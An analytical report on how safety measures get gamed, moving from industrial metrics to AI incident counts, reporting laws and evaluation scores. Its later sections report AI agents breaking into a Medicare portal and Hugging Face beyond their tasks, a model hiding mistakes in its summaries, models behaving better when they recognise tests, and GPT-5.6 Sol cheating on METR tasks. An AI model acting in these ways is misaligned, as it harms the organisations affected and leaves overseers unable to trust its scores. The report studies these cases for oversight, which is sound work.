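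The employer pays a bonus of b for each point on the measure. The manager increases each kind of effort until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens at a₁ = b × g₁ and a₂ = b × g₂. A noisy measure also makes the manager's pay uncertain, which is a burden worth r × b² × s² ÷ 2. The total gain is the value of the work minus the costs of effort and risk:

gain = b(f·g) − b²(|g|² + rs²) ÷ 2

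Here f·g means f₁g₁ + f₂g₂, and |g|² means g₁² + g₂². The gain is largest when

b = f·g ÷ (|g|² + rs²)

and at that point it equals

(f·g)² ÷ (2(|g|² + rs²))

Suppose only real control is worth anything, so f = (1, 0). In the table, the activity measure has no noise, but a unit of gaming raises it as much as a unit of real work. The outcome count is noisy but harder to game, since a unit of gaming improves it only 0.3 times as much as a unit of real work. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

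| Measure | g | rs² | Best bonus | Real effort | Gaming effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect measure | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Activity measure | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Outcome count, rare events | (1, 0.3) | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Outcome count, frequent events | (1, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

With the activity measure, the manager puts half of their effort into gaming it. The activity measure is still better than the outcome count when events are rare, because the count is so noisy that the employer can attach only a small bonus to it. When events are frequent, the outcome count is clearly better. The two are equally good when rs² is 0.91.

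Under the Poisson model, the variance of a count relative to its average is inversely proportional to the number of events expected, so a fall in rs² from 4 to 0.2 corresponds to 20 times as many events. If a site that expects one event a year has an rs² of 4, the outcome count becomes a better choice than the activity measure at between four and five events a year. A company with 20 such sites could therefore be better off using the outcome count, even though each site alone would not be. Hopkins makes this point without the algebra and calls it a "zoom effect". A death rate can show how well a whole industry manages safety, but a single site may go many years without a death.

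Hopkins's honesty argument enters the model through g₂, the amount by which gaming improves the measure. For the outcome count, g₂ is low if people hate lying and higher if they are as frightened as some of Network Rail's contractors. When events are frequent, the outcome count outperforms the activity measure as long as g₂ is below about 0.9. When events are rare, honesty barely matters because nearly all of the loss comes from noise. Even if nobody could game the count, the gain would still round to 0.10. A small site with few accidents therefore can't make its injury rate a good measure by persuading everyone to report.

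Tests do well in this model because a site can reduce the noise by running more of them. Suppose a test measure is twice as easy to game as the outcome count, with g = (1, 0.6). If the site runs enough tests to bring rs² down to 0.2, the gain is 0.32, which is higher than the activity measure's and doesn't depend on how often accidents happen.

The model leaves out the harm gaming does beyond wasting effort. Someone who hides a failure, for example, also stops others from fixing its cause. If each unit of gaming did half as much harm as a unit of real work does good, the gain from the frequent outcome count would fall from 0.39 to 0.28, barely above the activity measure's 0.25. The activity measure's gain might fall too, because weak repairs can do harm by taking hazards off the open list. In this version of the model, gaming also takes no time away from real work, whereas at the plant weak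 fixes crowded out proper repairs.

The manager in the model works only for the bonus. Real managers care about their staff and also respond to things outside their pay formula, as managers at Network Rail did. The model also has only one manager, who can't pass the pressure on to supervisors or contractors.

Perhaps most important, the employer in the model knows g, whereas in practice nobody knows beforehand how far people will be able to push a number. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) recommends "pre-gaming", or imagining how people could cheat a metric before introducing it. It also discusses remedies that the single-measure model can't represent. An employer can combine several measures that call for different behaviour, which are harder to game all at once, or set a minimum standard so that nobody gains by pushing the number above it. Both remedies can complicate the scheme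 and make it harder for staff to understand.

### Why a bad result is worth more than a good one

Gaming almost always makes a number look better, so a good result could come from good control or from gaming. Managers can learn something from a bad result even when they don't trust the people who produced it, because the result is bad despite any gaming.

Suppose a company has 200 sites, 100 with good control of their hazards and 100 with poor control. Without gaming, an indicator is right 90 percent of the time, so it shows red at 90 of the poor sites and 10 of the good ones. Now suppose gaming turns half of the red results green.

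| | Honest | Half the reds turned green |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sites showing red | 90 | 45 |
| Good sites showing red | 10 | 5 |
| Share of red sites that are poor | 90% | 90% |
| Poor sites showing green | 10 | 55 |
| Good sites showing green | 90 | 95 |
| Share of green sites that are poor | 10% | 37% |

A red result is as reliable as before, but a green one is much less reassuring. The reports now reveal only 45 of the company's 100 poor sites, where honest reports would have revealed 90. If only the poor sites gamed their results, a red result would be a little less reliable, at 82 percent, because the good sites would still have their 10 false alarms.

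Bad results are sometimes misleading. A new manager may report every minor problem in the first year so that the second looks like an improvement, and a department that wants a bigger budget may exaggerate its backlog. When the numbers are small, a bad result may be due to chance. A site with a high count is not necessarily more dangerous than one with a low count, because it may report more honestly. The events it recorded did happen, however, so its count is usually a minimum. A bad result on an activity measure may mean only that the work is late.

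Managers often accept good results and question bad ones. Whewell describes safety dashboards that use green, amber and red. Senior managers may expect everything to be green, and he says staff too often supply data that meet this expectation. He warns that "greens are not always good" and that anyone who sees a nearly perfect record should be cautious. He wants companies to reward people for reporting bad news honestly. A manager who punishes bad news will see fewer red results, and most of the missing ones will come from the sites that most needed attention.

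Bellamy and Sol recommend that a company look for new indicators, targets or tolerances whenever an existing indicator is always 100 percent on target. The near-perfect checklist scores in Ontario would qualify. The company can still keep the old indicator. If a site has reported for years that it does every alarm test on time, another 100 percent adds almost no information, but a drop to 85 percent would be worth a visit.

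## Incident counts for AI systems

Companies and regulators also count incidents involving AI systems. These counts are failure-in-use measures (type C), like an injury rate, and they too include only what people report. Somebody has to notice an incident, trace it to a particular model and judge it serious. Staff then have to report it inside the company, and the company has to disclose it to a regulator or the public.

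Losses at these five steps compound. If 80 percent of incidents get through each step, only about a third (0.8⁵) reach the count. If a developer goes from noticing 40 percent of its incidents to noticing 80 percent, its count doubles even though its models behave as before.

### Automated cars in California

Automated vehicles have a longer record than AI agents. For about a decade, California required companies testing them on public roads to report their "disengagements" every year. A disengagement occurs when the self-driving system gives up control because of a fault, or when the test driver has to take over for safety. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Anyone could divide a company's miles by its disengagements and rank companies by the result.

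The ranking depended heavily on judgement. The driver decided when to take over, and the company decided afterwards whether safety had required it. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles and each record 100 takeovers. One decides that safety required 20 of them and reports 5,000 miles per disengagement. The other applies a stricter standard, counts 50 and reports 2,000, though neither has lied. A company could also improve its figure by testing on quiet roads, or by telling drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would make the tests more dangerous.

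Companies did not have to include in their reports simulations or driving under a deployment permit, which allows a company to offer its vehicles to the public. A company's miles therefore dropped out of the count as it moved from testing to public service, when more people were exposed to its cars.

In December 2025, California's DMV proposed rules that would replace annual disengagement reports with reports of specific incidents (Transport Topics, *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*). It announced the final rules on 28 April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). One proposed replacement is a count of the notices police officers issue when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law. This takes the decision about what to count away from the company, but a car that runs a red light with no officer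 nearby still won't appear in the figures.

### What Cruise left out

A crash is harder to overlook than a disengagement, but a company can still describe it incompletely. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked but hit her, stopped, and then moved again with her underneath, according to *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (Products Liability Law Reporter, 2024).

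The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, requires companies to report such crashes quickly and to include what happened after the impact. Two of Cruise's reports did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. NHTSA learned this only from a video it had requested from Cruise.

A simple count of crashes would have been correct, since Cruise had reported this one. But the reports left out that the automated car moved off again after the collision. That detail mattered most for judging the system, because a human driver had caused the first collision and moving off again was the automated car's own failure.

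Fortune (2024) reported that California revoked Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a human driver, and that Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept at least two years of closer oversight. It also amended four other crash reports. The agreement requires Cruise to tell NHTSA how many vehicles it runs, how many miles they drive and whether they have drivers. NHTSA can use these figures to calculate a crash rate.

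### From an agent's run to a report

AI agents are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks, often without a person watching. An incident involving an agent may leave no injured person or damaged car, so noticing it can be the hardest step.

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. The agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, about the breach twelve weeks after it happened. OpenAI had found it only by reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs. The company said it saw no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

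Outsiders sometimes notice incidents first. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They used the wiki's edit history, which happened to preserve deleted pages.

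Tracing an incident to a model usually depends on the developer, because the developer holds the logs. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not yet know which model was responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Days later, OpenAI identified its own models as responsible. If OpenAI had not checked, it might have been impossible to add the incident to any developer's count.

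The next decision is how serious the event was. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident but regarded the wiki posts as an example of misalignment (behaviour the developers did not intend), similar to others it had already published. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* treats this distinction as real, because only the Hugging Face attack had security consequences for someone else. The distinction also affected who heard about each event. Affected organisations make similar judgements. Services Australia, for example, rated the Medicare breach "low" in impact.

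Any OpenAI employee can flag an incident, but senior safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The company introduced this procedure on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. More complex cases have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. If anyone later judges OpenAI by the share of reports it publishes on time, staff could raise that share by classifying more cases as complex.

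The affected organisation may also have a say in what the public hears and, like the developer, may want more time before anything is published. While Australian officials were still investigating the Medicare breach, the chief information security officer at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. He may have had good reasons, since his team was still checking how far the agent had got.

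### Late detection and late disclosure

Several developers disclosed incidents in 2026 long after they happened. The table separates the date of each event from the date the developer found it, where both are known.

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | 25 May 2026 | 16 September 2026 |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | Unclear | 30 July 2026 |
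| Google breach | May 2026 | Unclear | September 2026 |
| OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | 10 September 2026, to the Australian government |

The first row combines two accounts that appear to describe the same event. The Indian Express gives the date it happened, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the date OpenAI discovered it. Anadolu Agency reported the Anthropic dates in July 2026. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google confirmed its breach only after a press report.

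OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach and then at least 29 more to tell the Australian government. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, and a reporting deadline could have shortened the second. For the uploaded file, the first delay was more than seven months and the second was 114 days. The dates for Anthropic and Google give only the total delay, so it is unclear whether detection or reporting was slow.

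A long second delay does not prove concealment. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes OpenAI as saying it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". This is plausible, because a review of billions of runs could turn up many suspicious cases at once, and some would be false alarms. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still had grounds to complain. A company can warn an affected organisation of a possible security hole before finishing its investigation, and the agency took its portal offline the same day it confirmed the vulnerability.

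Showing that a company hid an incident requires evidence of what its staff knew and decided. There is some evidence of this kind about the wiki. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the posts for weeks and kept them hidden while dealing with the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

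The way OpenAI disclosed the problem also caused delay. It emailed its warning about Medicare at 2.42am on 10 September to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours, and the agency took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. A statistic based on when the government first received notice would leave out the nine days between the email and that date.

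### One incident or thousands

People can agree on the facts of an incident and still count it differently. In one of six cases OpenAI published in September, an unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into the summaries it used to continue its work. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries and reported them as one case. The 17,000 posts on the German wiki were likewise grouped as "the wiki incident". Both choices are reasonable, but another developer could count each run separately and appear far more dangerous.

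The counts also lack a good measure of exposure. Suppose a developer finds 10 break-ins among 2 billion runs, a rate of 5 per billion. If this kind of break-in requires internet access and only 1 percent of the runs had it, the rate among those runs is 500 per billion. NHTSA got mileage figures from Cruise for a similar reason, but a mile is a more standard unit than an agent's run, which might last two minutes or two days.

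OpenAI said its six cases "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc. It had often waited until it could combine several cases, or added them to the document that accompanies a new model. Comparing its published cases year by year would therefore partly measure its publishing habits.

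### What the law requires

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. These laws leave companies less discretion over reporting, but their thresholds differ.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines that run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. Providers have two days to report the most severe incidents, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

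OpenAI has signed the code, but The Next Web points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit neatly into any of the code's categories. OpenAI sent the Commission a report on the wiki anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not say when.

California's law, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) and the version of the definition published by FindLaw together show how high the threshold is. An incident counts if it is one of the following:

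- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
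- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and a state emergency official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The Medicare breach probably doesn't meet it either. The altered summaries come closer to the fourth category, because the models sometimes used them to hide mistakes or misbehaviour. The developer is the first to judge whether that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A large developer that wrongly decides not to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

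New York's RAISE Act has the shortest general deadline of the three. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. The state is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

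| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | AI Office and national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A state office |
| When the clock starts | Provider becomes aware | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Usual deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
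| Faster route | Included above | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None listed |

All three reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident. If the Medicare breach had been reportable under California's 15-day rule, OpenAI's 29 days would have been too long, but the 54 days before that would not have counted. A developer that monitors its agents less will find fewer incidents to report. OpenAI has proposed closing part of this gap by having SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass someone else's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

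The public will see little of what regulators receive. Reports under the EU code go to officials, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law, according to the text published by CounselStack. California's Office of Emergency Services must instead produce an anonymised summary each year, starting on 1 January 2027. The first summary could list no incidents and still be consistent with everything that happened in 2026, because a developer can break into another company without causing a "critical safety incident". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, argues that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

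### Public databases and press attention

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public database of AI incidents that draws on news stories. Another, the AI Incident Database, accepts submissions that link to published accounts. Both are useful for finding examples, but their counts partly measure what journalists choose to cover.

Suppose 100 incidents happen in one year and the press covers 10 percent of them, so the database gains 10 entries. The next year only 80 happen, but AI accidents have become a major story and the press covers 25 percent, so the database gains 20 entries. The annual count has doubled even though the number of incidents has fallen by a fifth.

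Something like this may have happened in 2026. The Hugging Face attack in July drew wide coverage and led OpenAI to review its old runs, which is how it found the Medicare breach from June. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a wave from July to September. A chart by date of occurrence would move some of them back to the spring, and one to October 2025. The second chart would be more accurate, but its most recent months would always look safer than they were, because some incidents would not have come to light yet.

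Editors also must decide what belongs in a database. The OECD records "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm, as well as incidents in which harm has occurred, so a count of all its entries includes both. One entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), classes a reorganisation at OpenAI as a hazard because the company had removed people who oversaw catastrophic risks. The explanation is labelled as AI-generated. Losing such a team may well matter for safety, but it is a different kind of event from a break-in. A similar change at a little-known company might never have made the news.

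Researchers can reduce these problems by tracking the same companies over time and counting only events with a confirmed victim. Measuring how much of the remaining trend comes from press attention is harder, because it would require a second record that does not depend on journalists, such as confidential reports to regulators. The reporting threshold for that record would have to be low enough to include break-ins.

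### Catastrophes that haven't happened

The catastrophes that developers and governments worry about most, such as an AI system helping someone kill thousands of people, have never occurred, so any accurate count of them is zero.

By the 3/n rule, n clean sessions can't rule out a chance of about 3/n per session. Over the next n sessions, the expected number of catastrophes could therefore be as high as

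n × 3/n = 3

whatever the value of n. A billion clean sessions may sound more impressive than a thousand, but the developer that ran a billion last year will probably run at least as many next year. To show from its record alone that the chance of a catastrophe next year is below 1 percent, it would need about 300 clean years at the same volume.

That calculation also assumes the system stays the same, but developers release new models every few months. If last year's model lacked the skill to design a dangerous pathogen, its sessions provide no evidence about how safely a more skilled model would handle the same request. Those sessions could not have led to that catastrophe, so n should exclude them.

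Counting smaller incidents gives larger numbers, but nobody knows how many unauthorised uploads or break-ins correspond to one catastrophe, or whether both have the same causes. The ratio may not be fixed, as with minor and major process accidents. A developer could halve its break-ins by restricting internet access without changing the risk from dangerous biological advice.

Incident counts are much better at disproving narrower claims. If a safety case depends on agents never entering systems without permission, the Medicare breach is enough to refute it, however many other runs went well.

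## Evaluation results and process measures for AI systems

AI developers can't count catastrophes that haven't happened, so they rely mostly on leading measures to argue that their models are safe. Some are activity measures (type A), such as the share of a model's traffic that staff monitor. Others are test measures (type B), such as how often a model gives a usable answer to a harmful request. The table lists common examples. Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses.

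| Measure | Type | How a developer could flatter it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations completed | A | Run short or easy ones |
| Red-team hours | A | Repeat attacks that are known to fail |
| Share of traffic monitored | A | Leave awkward traffic out of the total |
| Safety goals delivered | A | Set goals that only require starting work |
| Harmful-request success rate | B | Test with requests like those used in training |
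| Planted violations caught | B | Plant obvious ones |

These are all opportunities. The evidence that developers have used them is thinner, and it varies from one measure to the next.

### Safety goals and who grades them

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes an unusually detailed record of its safety work. Since February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has required it to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report on the dangers of its models. Anthropic describes the goals as public targets, not "hard commitments". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company has also said that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it.

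In the roadmap's log of changes from April to October 2026, Anthropic (2026) recorded five completed goals and retired one. A count of completed goals weights them equally, although they took very different amounts of work. Anthropic met the goal of launching ambitious security research projects "by selecting and beginning work on two projects". It met another by writing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards, and then decided not to set a follow-up goal. A third required building an automated red-teaming system that performed at least as well as hundreds of outside participants.

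The first goal was to launch projects, and Anthropic launched them, so none of this looks like gaming. But someone who sees only that the company completed a security goal might assume that its security had improved, when the work had only started.

The content of a goal can also change between setting it and scoring it. One Anthropic project was a small prototype of the company's main workflows under extreme security. Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September 2026 so that staff could work on more urgent security improvements. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", although it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original description. The first phase called only for an inventory and cost estimates, but the company also built working prototypes. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the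 earlier wording, so anyone can compare it with the result.

Anthropic also plans to have a third party check about once a year whether it has followed its policy. This review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a perfect result could show that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time but not that the risks were low.

### How much activity a developer monitors

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company monitors its frontier models "across most internal and external deployment settings", including every internal deployment that uses tools. Reported coverage depends on what the developer includes in the total. Suppose a developer runs 10 million agent sessions a month, of which 2 million use tools, and monitors 1.8 million of those. It can truthfully report coverage of 90 percent for sessions with tools or 18 percent for all sessions.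 If it then decides that 150,000 of the unmonitored sessions don't count as tool use, the 90 percent rises to 97 percent without any additional monitoring.

A developer can also measure its monitoring coverage against the wrong total in good faith. Until August 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered its riskiest work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in an evaluation, so OpenAI could have monitored all the work it considered riskiest and still missed them.

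OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitored work needs about 20 percent more computing as a result, which is a substantial reason to keep the list short.

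Coverage also doesn't measure how many violations the monitors catch. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging a concern, and staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes. A violation that the system never flags doesn't count as a late alert. To find out how often that happens, someone has to plant violations and count how many the monitors miss.

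### Tests that developers run on themselves

Test results come closer to showing whether a safeguard works. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Its automated red-teaming system competed with these outsiders on eight questions, each against three generations of the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had weeks or months.

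If the 24 comparisons were independent, the system could still have up to a 12 percent chance of losing the next one, by the logic behind the 3/n rule. They probably aren't, because successive classifiers from one company are likely to share weaknesses. If only the eight questions are independent trials, that upper bound is 31 percent. Anthropic both ran and judged the comparison, although it had published its criterion eight months earlier and plans to release more detail. Because the system won by getting past the classifiers, the result is good evidence that the system is a strong attacker, but not that the classifiers are strong.

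Under another of its goals, Anthropic checked a representative sample of its later-stage training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A recent re-run also found nothing. The data could be clean, or the check could be unable to recognise conflicts. Planting violations in the data would help show which. If the check found 45 of 50 planted conflicts, finding nothing else would be reassuring. If it found only five, that result would mean very little.

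Anthropic does something similar with its alignment assessments, which look for bad tendencies in a model's behaviour. It has tested its arguments about alignment on models it deliberately trained to be misaligned, though "not as extensively as we had intended". The value of these tests depends on how hard the planted problems are to find, and the developer also decides how hard to make them.

### Four ways to flatter a test

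A developer that runs many tests can publish only the best results. Suppose a model complies with 5 percent of harmful requests, and staff have ten test sets of 100 requests each. Any one set has a 12 percent chance of showing a compliance rate of 2 percent or less, and there is a 72 percent chance that at least one of the ten will. Outsiders can't easily rule out this kind of selection because developers decide which internal results to publish, but having the opportunity isn't evidence that developers do it.

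Developers also test for dangerous capabilities, where a low score is reassuring. Getting a model to perform at its best, called elicitation, takes effort, and a half-hearted attempt gives a lower score. Testing each task only once can also hide a dangerous capability, whereas with the sticky valve it was repeated attempts that hid the fault. If a model completes each dangerous task in 20 percent of attempts, a single attempt per task gives a score of about 20 percent. A criminal who can try a task ten times has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

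Anthropic (2026) documents a case of weak elicitation on its policy's update page. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, the company admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including letting the model reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts. It thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. The company disclosed the gaps itself, and nothing suggests that it wanted low scores.

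Training on items that resemble the test can lower the harmful-request success rate without doing much for real attacks. Suppose a model gives in to 1 percent of requests that resemble its training examples and 10 percent of all others. If 80 percent of the test requests resemble the training examples, the measured rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

Real attackers look for new approaches. If only 20 percent of their requests resemble the training examples, the rate in use is 8.2 percent.

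A monitor can lose its value in the same way. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning reveals bad intentions, the reasoning may look better while the behaviour stays the same. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, counts OpenAI's decision not to train against this reasoning as a good safety practice. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also recommend hiding the model's reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. These precautions suggest that developers think the risk is real, but the precautions can't show how much it has affected any published score.

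Finally, a developer can move the threshold that a result has to meet, and several such changes are documented. In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and then lengthened the interval to six months. In May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Both changes made the policy easier to comply with without making any model safer. Anthropic said the longer interval would prevent rushed testing, which is plausible because it had left some techniques out of the 2024 round. The requirements did become looser, but these changes don't establish that anyone loosened them to look better.

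Thresholds can also move the other way. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI rewrote its safety framework while tightening access and network controls.

Some thresholds are vague enough that a company could shift them without changing their wording. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Honest assessors could disagree about such a model, and the developer chooses the assessor.

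OpenAI has since proposed basing shared thresholds partly on perplexity, a seemingly more objective measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculated its published values with its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

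### When the model recognises the test

In all these cases, someone at the company has to make the measure look better than it should, or let that happen. With AI, the system under test can itself affect the result, which is largely not possible in industrial safety. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as nurses do when an auditor is watching. The result can then improve without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it.

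Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on a study published in September 2025. In one experimental training run, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. The researchers measured it from the model's written reasoning, so they could have missed cases where the model recognised a test without writing that down.

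The same study found evidence that awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. Models acted covertly less often when their reasoning showed that they recognised a test than when it did not. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement they saw after training models not to scheme.

How much this distorts a test depends on two rates. If a is the share of test runs in which the model is aware, u is its rate of misbehaviour when unaware and v is its rate when aware, then

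measured rate = (1 − a) × u + a × v

In the worst case, a model that misbehaves in 5 percent of runs when unaware of being tested never does so when aware. If it is aware in 2 percent of test runs, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 4.9 percent, and if it is aware in 20.6 percent, the rate is 4.0 percent. The model would appear to have improved by about a fifth, although its behaviour in ordinary use was the same.

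An error of that size is tolerable for many purposes, but if awareness reached 80 percent, the test would give 1 percent, a fifth of the true figure. The calculation also assumes that the written reasoning records every case of awareness. If it records only half of them, the error at 20.6 percent is about twice as large.

Evaluators can correct for test recognition by discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test, if the model recognises all kinds of test about equally often. But the scenarios with the strongest incentives to misbehave may also be the most artificial, and so the easiest to recognise. Discarding those runs would then remove the cases most likely to produce misbehaviour.

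OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. This would warn developers when their tests were losing value. It would also create another measure that could be gamed, since training could make a model mention tests less often without making it worse at recognising them.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

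A model can also try to get a good score without doing the task. METR encountered this in June 2026, when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

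The score depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours the model would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it could handle tasks that take a person almost seven working weeks. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

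No way of scoring attempts that involve cheating is clearly correct. Counting them all as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with skills it didn't use. Discarding them left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been the most informative. The score also depends on how much cheating METR caught, since any it missed would have counted as success.

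METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test was meant to rely less on evidence from the developer.

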